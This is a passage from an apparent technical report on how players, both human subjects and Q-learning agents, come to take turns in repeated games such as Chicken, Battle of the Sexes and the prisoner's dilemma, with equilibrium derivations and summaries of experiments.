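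The players can't use just any p. A player is willing to randomize only if insisting and yielding are worth the same to it, and this depends on how often the other player insists. Let G be the discounted value of alternating from a good turn, B the value of alternating from a bad turn, and V the value of being about to randomize. From the earlier formula for an alternating stream, G = (T+δS)/(1−δ²) and B = (S+δT)/(1−δ²). If the other player insists with probability p, then

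- insisting is worth p(P+δV) + (1−p)G,
- yielding is worth pB + (1−p)(R+δV).

Both expressions equal V in equilibrium. V also appears inside them because when both players make the same move, they are back where they started. The p they use now therefore has to be consistent with the p they expect to use later.

### A resource worth 1 to a lone claimant

The simplest example is the radio link, where only a lone claimant gets anything. With T = 1 and the other payoffs 0, Lau and Mui's method gives G = 1/(1−δ²) and B = δG (this report's own calculation).

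A player who claims the resource gets G if the other player waits, and otherwise has to try again in the next round. Hence V = pδV + (1−p)G, or

V(1−δp) = (1−p)G.

A player who waits gets δG if the other player claims, because its own turn comes next, and otherwise it too has to try again. Hence V = pδG + (1−p)δV, or

V(1−δ+δp) = pδG.

Multiplying each equation by the other's left-hand coefficient and setting the results equal removes V and G:

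(1−p)(1−δ+δp) = pδ(1−δp).

Expanding both sides and moving everything to the left gives (1−δ)(1−p−δp²) = 0. Since δ is below 1, the second factor must be zero, so

**δp² + p − 1 = 0**, and therefore p = (√(1+4δ) − 1)/(2δ).

In a given round, exactly one player claims with probability 2p(1−p), because it can be either player. The expected number of rounds up to and including the first uncontested claim is therefore 1/(2p(1−p)).

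| δ | Probability of claiming, p | Expected rounds to the first uncontested claim | Average payoff per round, each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 6.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 2.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 0.49 |

A player who waits while the other claims gets the resource one round later. Patient players mind this delay less, so they claim less often, which shortens the conflict. As δ approaches 1, p approaches 0.618 and the expected number of rounds falls toward 2.12. If each player instead tossed a fair coin to decide whether to claim, they would need 2 rounds on average, the fewest possible for any common value of p.

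If the players could agree in advance who starts, they would average 0.5 each. Without an agreement, they lose 44% of that at δ = 0.5, but about 1% at δ = 0.99. Lau and Mui prove that this loss goes to zero as δ approaches 1 in all the games they study. Patient players therefore lose little by having no agreement, even when they settle who starts barely any faster than impatient players do.

The prospect of taking turns also affects how hard the players compete for the first turn. Suppose the first player to claim alone kept the resource forever. A player who waited while the other claimed would then get nothing, so claiming would never be worse than waiting, and would be better if there was any chance that the other would wait. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players would claim in every round and neither would ever get anything.

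Bhaskar (2000) compared these two conventions in games where yielding to an insistent opponent is the best reply. According to Lau and Mui, he found that players insist more when the first winner keeps the better role, so coordination takes longer. In a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2 and δ = 0.9, players who will alternate afterwards insist with probability 0.53 and need 2.0 rounds on average to coordinate. If the winner always keeps the payoff of 3, they insist with probability 0.84 and need 3.7 rounds. Each then averages 1.96 a round, slightly less than the 2 it would get by giving in permanently from the start.

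Strict alternation favors whoever starts. Bhaskar's fairer convention gives the next good turn to whichever player is behind in discounted payoffs. This can remove the starter's advantage entirely, but it produces an irregular sequence that changes with δ. Lau and Mui report that the convention is modestly more efficient than simple alternation, and that people in experiments usually swap every round.

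### When there is exactly one such equilibrium

Lau and Mui assume that T exceeds S and that T + S exceeds both 2R and 2P, so the players earn the most in total when they make different choices. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and the Chicken game with payoffs 7, 6, 0, 2, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total in both. In the remaining games, whenever δ meets the condition given earlier for alternation itself, exactly one equilibrium of this kind exists, and both players use the same p in it.

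Eliminating V from the two indifference conditions, as in the example, gives a quadratic equation ap² + bp + c = 0 with

- a = δ[(1+δ)(P−R) − (T−S)],
- b = (1−δ²)P + (1+δ)²R − T − (1+2δ)S,
- c = T + δS − (1+δ)R.

With T = 1 and the other payoffs 0, this becomes −δp² − p + 1 = 0, the equation found above. There is only one solution between p = 0 and p = 1 because a quadratic with opposite signs at the two ends of an interval crosses zero exactly once in between. At p = 0 the quadratic equals c, which is always positive under Lau and Mui's assumptions. At p = 1 it equals (1+δ)P − (S+δT), which is negative exactly when a player on its bad turn prefers alternation to permanent mutual insistence.

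This uniqueness applies only to players who use this strategy, and the repeated game has many other equilibria. Lau and Mui's result gives the p a player should use if it expects the other player to randomize and then alternate, but doesn't give a reason to expect this.

### More conflict usually means more delay

When the good turn is much better than the bad one, the players have more reason to fight over who gets it first. Lau and Mui measure this "degree of conflict" by the ratio T/S, keeping T + S and the other two payoffs fixed. The following figures were calculated for this report, for games with R = P = 0 and δ = 0.9.

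| T, S | Degree of conflict | Probability of insisting | Expected rounds until choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 2.01 |
| 4, 1 | 4 | 0.58 | 2.06 |
| 5, 0 | infinite | 0.64 | 2.16 |

Lau and Mui prove that the expected delay always rises with the degree of conflict when P > S, and also when S > P ≥ R. In these games p is above one half, the value at which the players coordinate fastest, so a stronger temptation to insist slows coordination by pushing p higher.

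In Chicken, greater conflict can shorten the delay. A head-on collision is so bad for both players that each may yield more than half the time, and the delay then comes mostly from both yielding at once. Making the good turn more attractive brings the probability of yielding down towards one half, which shortens the delay. Lau and Mui illustrate this with R = 90, P = 10, T + S = 200 and δ = 0.6. From their formula, the expected delay is 2.20 rounds when T is twice S, 2.00 when it is four times S and 2.03 when it is nine times S. Lau and Mui acknowledge that these differences are small, so an experiment would need other payoffs to test the theory well.

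### Turn-taking in the laboratory

Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, tested whether people come to alternate. They recruited 192 students at the University of Hong Kong to play the game of two fishermen choosing between a good spot and a bad one, with neutral labels. After every round, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die and ended the match on a 0, so the continuation probability was 0.9. Matches lasted 10 rounds on average. Each student played seven matches, each against a different person, and couldn't communicate with their opponents.

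Half the students played a low-conflict version and half played a high-conflict one. In both, each player in a pair that alternated earned an average of 70 per round.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good spot alone, bad spot alone (T, S) | 98, 42 | 120, 20 |
| Both at the good spot (P) | 49 | 60 |
| Both at the bad spot (R) | 21 | 10 |
| Minimum δ for alternation | 1/7 | 2/3 |
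| Pairs that took turns, in matches longer than four rounds | 40% (92 of 232) | 19% (43 of 232) |

The continuation probability was well above the minimum in both versions, yet most pairs never alternated. In those pairs, both students usually went to the good spot round after round, which is also an equilibrium. Once a pair started taking turns, it almost never stopped (9 cases in 664 matches). The students' main difficulty was therefore starting to alternate.

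The rates also depended heavily on whether the two players had successfully taken turns with someone else in an earlier match. The results below are for matches longer than four rounds.

| Players with turn-taking experience | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The continuation probability was the same in every row, so it can't explain the rise from 7% to 100%. Some of the rise may be due to selection, because Cason and colleagues did not assign experience at random, and students who were inclined to take turns from the start were more likely to succeed in an early match. But alternation also became more common overall. Between the first match and the last two, it rose from 18% to 52% of pairs in the low-conflict version and from 4% to 24% in the high-conflict version.

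Cason and colleagues also compared the results with the randomizing strategy. It correctly predicts less turn-taking when conflict is high, but it predicts too much turn-taking in the early matches and too little when both players are experienced. The quadratic above gives a rough estimate of the first error. With δ = 0.9, players should go to the good spot with probability 0.72 in the low-conflict game and 0.90 in the high-conflict game. If so, 87% of low-conflict pairs and 56% of high-conflict pairs should have made different choices at least once in the first four rounds and then gone on to alternate. Only 20% and 7% of inexperienced pairs alternated.

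In the high-conflict version, inexperienced players went to the bad spot in about 10% of the early rounds, which is close to what the strategy requires. This suggests that the shortfall arose mainly after one player yielded. The other often kept going to the good spot instead of treating the yield as the first half of an exchange. Lau and Mui's model assumes that both players know from the start that they should alternate once their choices differ, but the students had to discover this for themselves.

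### Teaching a partner to take turns

A player who already knows the pattern can demonstrate it by going to the bad spot in one round, the good spot in the next and then the bad spot again, whatever the other player does. Cason and colleagues call this teaching. Teaching is easy to recognize in this game because going to the bad spot always lowers a player's payoff in the current round. They identified a teacher in 141 of the 145 matches in which a pair took turns. In 42 of these, only one of the players had turn-taking experience, and that player was the teacher in 29 of the 42.

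Most learners responded quickly. In the most common case, the teacher went to the bad spot in the first round and the learner went there in the second. The median pair needed three rounds to establish alternation. In one slower match, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the learner stayed at the good spot, and the learner started to alternate only after the teacher had apparently given up.

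Experience can therefore settle who goes first, in a way that the theory for identical players leaves out. The player who knows the pattern takes the first bad turn, and the other player gets the first good turn without having to understand why. But if both players know the pattern, they are symmetric again and may both try to take the bad turn first. Both players chose the bad turn in under 1% of all rounds, but in over 16% of first rounds when both were experienced. These pairs resolved the conflict quickly, since all of them took turns in the longer matches.

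Cason and colleagues found little sign that learners exploit teachers by pretending not to understand. Players with turn-taking experience went to the bad spot at least once in 148 of 151 longer matches, and those who held out earned no more than those who didn't.

Whether teaching was worthwhile depended on the payoffs. Yielding to a player at the good spot reduced the yielding player's payoff by 7 in the low-conflict version and by 40 in the high-conflict one.

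| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's average payoff if teaching succeeded | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Teacher's average payoff if it failed | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Payoff if both always choose the good spot | 49 | 60 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 4% | 51% |
| Actual success rate | 48% | 32% |

In the high-conflict version, teachers averaged about 58, less than the 60 they would have got if both players had always gone to the good spot. Alternation was an equilibrium, and the players were patient enough for it, but the typical teacher did worse by trying to start it. This is a serious problem for any theory in which patience is enough to produce turn-taking. The equilibrium condition compares continuing to alternate with breaking off when the other player is already following the pattern. A player deciding whether to start also has to consider how likely the other is to catch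 on, how long that will take and how much they will lose by taking bad turns that aren't reciprocated. A high δ makes those losses easier to accept, but the player still doesn't know whether the other will respond.

### When payoffs are private

Players can also avoid getting in each other's way by using private information. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied a game in which this is a real alternative to taking turns. In every round, each player privately draws a whole number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely, and then chooses to enter or stay out. A player who stays out gets 0, one who enters alone gets its number, and if both enter, each gets a third of its number. Entering is always better for the individual in a single round, but the pair does better if only one enters.

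Two players can alternate regardless of their private numbers, which gives them a combined average of 3 a round. Each can instead enter with a 3, 4 or 5 and stay out with a 1 or 2. This cutoff strategy gives the pair 2.88, compared with 2 if both always enter. It also breaks the symmetry between identical players, because their private numbers differ. Exactly one player enters in 48% of rounds, almost as often as if each tossed a fair coin, and that player always has the higher number.

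Kaplan and Ruffle had students at Ben-Gurion University play the game for 80 rounds with the same partner. The students knew when the game would end, so there was no continuation probability. In one version they saw their partner's number after each round, and in the other they never saw it. Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number and repeated both versions with new students. The last two columns show the share of students whose choices best fitted each pattern.

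| Numbers drawn | Partner's number shown? | Students | Alternating | Any cutoff that means sometimes staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | afterwards | 62 | 3% | 83% |
| 1 to 5 | never | 62 | 8% | 72% |
| 101 to 105 | afterwards | 60 | 73% | 3% |
| 101 to 105 | never | 70 | 64% | 6% |

Patience doesn't explain the first two rows. Kaplan and Ruffle calculate that, in an endless version of the original game, alternation needs a δ of at least 0.68 and the best cutoff strategy needs at least 0.73 when players see each other's numbers. Alternation required less patience and paid slightly more, but hardly anyone used it. Most students also chose cutoffs when they never saw each other's numbers, even though a fixed cutoff isn't an equilibrium at any δ in that case. A player can enter with a 1, and the partner will assume the number was high.

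Kaplan and Ruffle considered two explanations. The first is that a player can follow a cutoff strategy alone, while alternation works only if both players adopt it. Several students started to alternate but gave up when their partner didn't join in. The second is that a player following a cutoff strategy gives up little, since it stays out only when its number is low. Adding 100 to the numbers removed only the second advantage. A player now gave up nearly as much by staying out with 101 as with 105, and alternation earned the pair 103 a round against 77 for the best cutoff strategy. Most students switched to alternation, so they were willing to overcome the difficulty of coordinating once cutoff strategies meant giving up much more.

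Showing the numbers afterwards helped pairs start alternating, although players don't need them to alternate. A player who stays out with 105 and then enters with 101 is clearly not following a cutoff, so its partner can recognize an invitation to take turns. The overall rate of staying out settled at about 40% by round 17 when students saw these numbers, but only by round 40 when they didn't. As with the teachers in Hong Kong, progress depended on whether the partner could recognize the pattern.

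Most students in the second pair of experiments alternated for much of the 80-round game and abandoned the pattern only at the end. The known end makes this more surprising, because the only equilibrium is for both players to enter in every round, however patient they are, by the same backward reasoning that applies to the prisoner's dilemma. When students saw their partner's numbers, the share of decisions to stay out fell from about 40% to 23% in round 79 and 5% in round 80. Like Dal Bó's students, they reacted to the known end without reasoning all the way back from it.

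## Which equilibria simple learners reach

The students in these experiments could remember earlier partners, count rounds and try to teach each other, whereas a Q-learner that remembers one round chooses its actions using only a table of eight numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners have three equilibria, none of which is turn-taking.

### Three equilibria among sixteen strategies

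The table prescribes one of two moves in each of four situations, so a learner has 16 pure strategies to choose from. Usui and Ueda tested all 16 in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, the source of the earlier formulas for two GRIM players. They gave both players the same strategy, calculated the eight values a learner would arrive at, and checked whether the prescribed move had the higher value in every situation.

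The test resembles subgame perfection, because a learner that explores also learns the value of each move in situations its strategy normally avoids. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) notes that, with a suitable opening move, a pair of strategies that passes the test is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium among strategies with finite memory.

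Three strategies pass the test over a range of discount factors. The last two columns show the conditions applied to two sets of payoffs, each listed in the order T, R, P, S.

| Strategy used by both players | Condition | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | none | any δ | any δ |
| GRIM | δ > (T−R)/(T−P) | δ > 1/2 | δ > 1/3 |
| WSLS | δ > (T−R)/(R−P) | never | δ > 1/2 |

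A player who defects on a win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) partner gains T − R immediately, then loses R − P in the single round of mutual defection that follows. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), both amounts are 2, but the loss comes a round later and is discounted to 2δ, so it is too small to deter defection at any δ below 1. The only equilibria for learners playing with these payoffs are always-defect and GRIM.

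Both players use the same strategy in 16 of the 256 possible pairs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) list the same three equilibria as the only ones in this game and credit the result to Usui and Ueda and to Meylahn and Janssen (2022).

### Why alternation is missing

These results show that alternation is absent but don't give a simple reason for it. The following argument is my own derivation, which I then test against the published cases.

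Suppose the other player follows a fixed memory-one strategy g, so that it plays g(x) after the outcome x. The value of playing a after x is then

Q(x, a) = u(a, g(x)) + δ·max_b Q(y, b),

where u(a, g(x)) is the payoff from the two moves and y, the next situation, consists of those same two moves. The outcome x affects this value only through g(x). If the other player is about to make the same move after two different outcomes, the learner's best reply is the same after both. In short, the best reply depends only on what the other player is about to do. Ueda proves a version of this for players who remember two rounds. If one player's move doesn't depend on the earlier of the two rounds, neither does the other player's best reply.

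Now suppose that two players alternate and that each always has a strictly best move. On its good turn, a player defects while the other cooperates, and on its bad turn it cooperates while the other defects. By the rule above, after mutual cooperation or mutual defection it must also do the opposite of what the other player is about to do. The two players must therefore make different moves after every outcome.

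After mutual defection, one player yields and the other, B, insists. If B refuses a bad turn, both players defect, and B gets a good turn in the next round, just as it would have if it had accepted. B receives P by refusing and S by accepting, with the same future either way. Since P exceeds S in the prisoner's dilemma, B refuses whatever the value of δ. A pair of pure memory-one strategies can therefore punish at most one player for refusing its bad turn.

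Neither of the punishments described earlier for keeping players to the pattern works when players remember only one round. The first was to defect forever after a breach, but a player can end that punishment by yielding once after mutual defection, because the pair then starts alternating again. Yielding is worthwhile when δ is above (P−S)/(T−P), which is the same condition that makes bad turns worth taking. The second punishment was to restart the pattern with the offender on its bad turn, but the players can't tell who the offender was, because mutual defection looks the same whoever was due to yield.

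Usui and Ueda's cases agree with this. Four of the 16 strategies defect after cooperating alone and cooperate after defecting alone, so two players already taking turns would continue to do so. The four strategies differ in what they do after both players cooperate or both defect.

| After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | When it is an equilibrium if both use it |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | never |
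| cooperate | defect (this is TFT) | only if T+S = R+P and δ = (T−R)/(R−S) |
| defect | cooperate | only if T+S = R+P and δ = 1 |
| defect | defect | only if δ = (P−S)/(T−P) |

In the last row, Usui and Ueda print T − S in the denominator, but their equations give T − P. The exceptions are cases where players are exactly indifferent between two moves, so even the smallest change in δ or the payoffs removes them. The third also requires δ = 1, which the model excludes.

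The derivation also covers pairs with different strategies. Usui and Ueda consider only games in which steady cooperation yields more than alternation, but the derivation doesn't depend on whether T + S exceeds 2R. With payoffs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, alternation yields more, and fully rational players can sustain it at any δ above 1/7. Two Q-learners with one round of memory can't sustain it even at δ = 0.99, because when it is player B's turn to receive 0, B gets 0 now and 8 next round by cooperating, but 1 now and 8 next round by defecting.

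Best replies also show how an alternating pair can end up in mutual defection. Suppose two TFT players are alternating, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6. As Garrido-Merchán found, the best reply to TFT here is to do the opposite of what it is about to do. Since TFT copies the learner's last move, the learner does this by switching its own move every round. If one player learns this, the pair still alternates, but that player no longer reacts to its partner. The partner's best reply is therefore to defect in every round, and the first player's best reply is then to do the same.

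The turn-taking pattern still fails when exploration is small, because the advantage of refusing a bad turn doesn't shrink to zero as exploration does. Lau and Mui's randomizing strategy would help and needs only one round of memory, but it requires the two moves to be worth exactly the same, and a Q-learner picks whichever move currently has the higher estimate. Longer memory solves the problem differently, by letting players see who broke the pattern.

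### The same check for Chicken

In Chicken, S is larger than P, so player B no longer has a reason to refuse its bad turn. If it went straight, it would get P instead of S and gain nothing afterwards. The other player has even less reason to refuse, because it would get P and then face another bad turn. So both players accept their bad turns at any δ.

The good turn is now the harder one to keep. As before, the players must make different moves after every outcome, so after both have swerved, one of them goes straight and the other swerves again. Consider the player who goes straight in that situation. If it swerves on a good turn, it gets R instead of T, but it has another good turn in the next round. With G and B again standing for the values of alternating from a good turn and from a bad turn, the player keeps going straight if

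T + δB > R + δG.

The difference G − B is (T−S)/(1+δ), which gives

**T − R > δ(R − S).**

If T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, alternation is a strict equilibrium for δ below 1/2. A more patient player prefers to keep swerving, because the other player then swerves too and both get 3 in every round instead of the average of 2.5 they get by alternating. This upper limit on δ is the same as the one found earlier for two TFT players, and it doesn't restrict δ if T + S is at least 2R.

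| Game | T, R, P, S | Alternation as a strict memory-one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | never |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 3, 1, 0 | never |
| Chicken | 7, 6, 0, 2 | δ < 1/4 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | δ < 1/2 |
| Chicken | 7, 4, 0, 2 | any δ |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3, 0, 0, 2 | any δ |
| Radio link | 1, 0, 0, 0 | never |

The earlier result that Chicken players can take turns at any δ assumed a schedule of odd and even rounds. A learner that remembers only the last round can't tell odd rounds from even ones, so it must infer whose turn it is from what both players just did. A patient player can therefore change the pattern by swerving.

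One pair of strategies that works in Chicken is the pair from the example above, in which one player flips its own last move every round and the other plays TFT. The flipping player in effect sets a schedule, and the TFT player follows it one round late. In the prisoner's dilemma the TFT player would do better to always defect, but in Chicken it has to swerve whenever the other goes straight.

Turn-taking fails only narrowly on the radio link. A device whose rival is about to transmit gets 0 whether it transmits or waits. If it is the device that transmits after a collision, its future payoffs are also the same either way, so it is indifferent. But a rival that explores sometimes stays silent on its own turn, and the device benefits from this only if it transmits. That small advantage is enough to make the device prefer transmitting out of turn.

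All of these alternating equilibria also require the two players to have different strategies, because after both insist, one must yield and the other must not. Learners can develop this difference by chance only if they have separate tables. Two copies that share one table always have the same strategy, like the two identical radio devices described earlier.

### How the discount factor selects among the equilibria

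An equilibrium matters for learners only if their estimates return to it after a disturbance. Geng and colleagues prove that the estimates do return if every move the pair of strategies prescribes is strictly the best one, provided that the learners update from the average of a batch of experience and the disturbance isn't too large. The proof applies to games in general, so it covers the alternating equilibria in Chicken. It requires strictly best moves, which excludes strategies that form an equilibrium only because a player is exactly indifferent between moves, as in the table of alternating strategies.

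For the donation game with cost c and benefit b, they find that GRIM needs δ > c/b to be stable and WSLS needs δ > c/(b−c). With b = 3 and c = 1, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. TFT isn't stable at any δ. A learner facing a TFT player learns to always cooperate if δ > c/b and to always defect if δ < c/b. It never does best by alternating, which fits the earlier finding that the window for alternation is empty in the donation game.

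Geng and colleagues also report that GRIM becomes unstable when δ is large and exploration is rare, although these conditions suggest that a higher δ can only help cooperation. WSLS remains stable. This happens because, after a breach, both GRIM players defect until they cooperate by accident in the same round. A patient player can do better by cooperating deliberately, so that a single accident by the other player is enough to restore mutual cooperation. Each attempt is unlikely to succeed, but the reward lasts until the next accident, which is a long time when accidents are rare.

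An own calculation for the donation game gives the size of the effect. Let e = ε/2 be the probability that a player makes the move it rates lower. Then GRIM is stable if

c/[b(1−e)(1−2e)] < δ < c/[(1−2e)(c+eb)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the range of discount factors is 0.39 to 0.966 when the exploration rate ε is 0.1, and 0.34 to 0.995 when ε is 0.01. The upper limit therefore matters only for very patient learners. This limit exists when ε is below 1 − 2c/b, which is 1/3 here. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players don't face this problem because they return to cooperation after both have defected.

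### How much time learners spend in each equilibrium

Many experiments gradually reduce exploration to zero, after which the learners keep their current strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer study learners that never stop exploring, because a real pricing program, for example, has to keep up with changing demand. Such learners don't settle permanently on any equilibrium, because random moves eventually shift their estimates enough to change a strategy. It is therefore more useful to measure the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies.

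Meylahn and Schäfer predict this share from the gaps between the values of the two moves. A learner changes its strategy when its estimates of these values switch order, which happens most easily where the gap is smallest. They therefore compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) with the smallest gap under always-defect.

Without exploration, the calculation is short. (These are gaps in total discounted value.) A player facing constant defection loses P − S by cooperating, so that is the gap for always-defect. Two WSLS players are most vulnerable when both are about to cooperate. A defection there gains T − R now and costs R − P one round later, so the gap is δ(R−P) − (T−R). WSLS has the larger minimum gap if

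δ > [(T−R) + (P−S)]/(R−P).

With exploration at a constant rate ε, Meylahn and Schäfer obtain the critical value

**δᶜ = 2(T+P−R−S) / {(1−ε)[2(R−P) + ε(P+S−R−T)]}.**

For the donation game without exploration, this threshold is 2c/(b−c), twice the δ at which WSLS becomes an equilibrium. Between these two values of δ, WSLS is an equilibrium, but learners should spend most of their time defecting. The following values are for c = 1.

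| b | GRIM is an equilibrium above | WSLS is an equilibrium above | WSLS predominates above | The same, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At b = 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The same is true for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the formula gives 1.5 without exploration.

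The formula is a rule of thumb, since it leaves out how strongly the estimates fluctuate and covers only two of the equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85 and ten starting points for each combination. Each run lasted 200 million rounds. They scored the predictions with the macro F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and averages over the two outcomes. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

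The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 overall. It scored about 0.95 in predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Exploration explains part of the difference. Two WSLS players who each explore at a rate of 0.2 both cooperate in only about 67% of rounds, since each unplanned defection also leads to a round of mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret the formula as marking where defection stops prevailing, not where full cooperation begins.

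The learners hardly ever reached GRIM in these runs, although it was an equilibrium in many of them. Meylahn and Schäfer also tested only fairly low discount factors, up to 0.85, partly because more patient learners often hadn't settled into stable shares even after 200 million rounds.

Rounds in which only one player cooperated were most common near the predicted boundary and on its cooperative side, and the two players split the roles equally. Meylahn and Schäfer count the equal split as a reason to treat such rounds as cooperative, because alternating between the roles pays more than mutual defection in the games they studied. But equal shares over millions of rounds don't show that the players took turns, because exploration can also produce them. Two WSLS players, or two that always defect, choose the same move unless one of them explores. At an exploration rate of 0.1, exploration alone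 makes 9.5% of rounds one-sided, divided equally between the players on average. Identifying turn-taking would require knowing how often the players swapped roles from one round to the next.

Learners can still pass through alternation for a while. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, if learning is slow enough, the pair will keep returning to every combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, one best reply to TFT is to play the opposite of one's own last move. Two players who both do this will alternate if their last moves differed. But each would do better by always defecting, because its partner's moves don't depend on its own.

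### Basins of attraction

If exploration is rare or eventually stops, the learners' initial estimates largely determine where they end up. The combinations of initial estimates that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. The two players have 16 estimates between them, so mapping the basins is difficult even for this small game.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) analyse one learning path in detail, in which two players share a Q-table and begin by always defecting. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of δ = 0.6 and no exploration, permanent defection is worth 2.5 in total and permanent cooperation 7.5.

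1. The players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5. If the initial estimate for cooperating in that situation is higher, say 3, cooperation eventually looks better and both try it.
2. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they now switch back and forth together between cooperating and defecting.
3. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only about 4.4 in this cycle. If the initial estimate for cooperating there is higher, say 5, they eventually stop defecting. They then follow WSLS and cooperate from that point on.

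If the initial estimate in the first step were 2 instead of 3, the players would defect forever, even though the discount factor, the payoffs and the set of equilibria would be the same. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners that explore. They also find similar behavior in neural-network versions of Q-learning, where programmers can't set the initial estimates directly.

The speed of updating also affects the basins. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) study agents that keep their strategy fixed for a batch of rounds while they estimate what each move is worth, then shift the values they act on part of the way towards the new estimates. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma simplified to two situations, GRIM and always-defect are both equilibria when δ lies between two thresholds, which depend on the payoffs and the exploration rate but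 not on the speed of updating. The speed influences which equilibrium the agents reach only when δ is in this range.

To see why speed matters, suppose an agent currently rates defection 1 point above cooperation, while its new estimates put cooperation 4 points ahead. If it moves a tenth of the way toward the new estimates after each batch, it switches to cooperation after three batches. If it instead starts with defection 4 points ahead and the new estimates favor cooperation by 1, switching takes 16 batches. By then the other agent may have changed its strategy, and cooperation may no longer be the better move. An agent that adopts its new estimates completely switches after one batch in both cases.

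Martucci and colleagues find that agents that update more slowly more often reach whichever equilibrium the value gaps favor, whether that is GRIM or defection. Programmers commonly slow updating to stabilize learning, and doing so may also change how often their agents cooperate.

Chance can move learners from one basin to another. Geng and colleagues find that agents updating from smaller batches leave defection sooner, because small samples give noisier estimates. According to Martucci and colleagues, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that this noise roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with learning from exact averages.

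Learners can also appear to settle on behavior that isn't an equilibrium. In a donation game, cooperating gives the other player b and takes c from the cooperator, so defecting is always better when players have no memory. Yet Geng and colleagues find that learners with optimistic initial estimates can keep cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), because they explore too rarely to correct those estimates. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A steady pattern in a simulation therefore isn't enough to show that neither learner could do better.

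These basin calculations all concern the prisoner's dilemma or games without memory, and none gives the basin of alternation in Chicken. Martucci and colleagues cite a proof by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues (2026) that Q-learning converges to strict equilibria of this kind from nearby starting points. Two learners that reach alternation in Chicken should therefore keep alternating, at a suitable δ. The proof leaves open how large the surrounding basins are, so it doesn't establish how often two learners would reach alternation.

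### Cyclic patterns in an earlier study

If two memory-one players keep their strategies fixed and don't explore, their play must eventually repeat, because a round has only four possible outcomes. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 such cycles, including alternation.

Ding and colleagues used a donation game with a cost of 0.2 and a benefit of 1.2. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is an equilibrium of this game when the discount factor δ is above 0.2, but the learners sustained high cooperation only above a derived limit of about 0.57. The learning rate also had to be low enough, below about 0.51 at δ = 0.9. Learners that were both impatient and quick to discard old experience ended up defecting.

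To see which cycles were stable, Ding and colleagues let pairs learn for four million rounds and then switched exploration off. They did this 2,000 times at each of several costs and for four combinations of δ and the learning rate. Only four patterns appeared:

- both players always cooperated;
- both always defected;
- both switched together between cooperating and defecting;
- one always cooperated while the other switched between cooperating and defecting.

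The learners did not reach alternation. This matters little in a donation game, because taking turns produces only half the total payoff of steady cooperation.

In the last pattern, one player also switches its move repeatedly, but the same player benefits every time. This pattern appeared mainly in the region between stable cooperation and defection, and Ding and colleagues describe it as a passing stage between the two. Under the rule about best replies, it can't be a strict equilibrium, because the exploiting player's partner cooperates in every round, so if defecting is the better reply in one round, it is also the better reply in the next.

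## Experiments with learners sharing one resource

The donation games in which Ding and colleagues looked for cyclic patterns give learners little reason to alternate. The Battle of the Exes and the Honey-Jar Game are better tests of turn-taking, because no other pattern in either game gives players a higher total payoff than alternating.

### How people play the Battle of the Exes

For *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) recruited 568 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play a game in pairs. Each player sent an avatar towards one of two targets. One was worth 1 cent, and the other 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version. When one player reached a target alone, the other automatically got the value of the other target. If both were at the same target, neither got anything. Pairs played 60 rounds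 at low stakes or 50 at high stakes.

In the "ballistic" version, both players secretly chose a target and then couldn't change course, so each round was a single simultaneous choice. In the "dynamic" version, they saw each other move and could turn around at any time.

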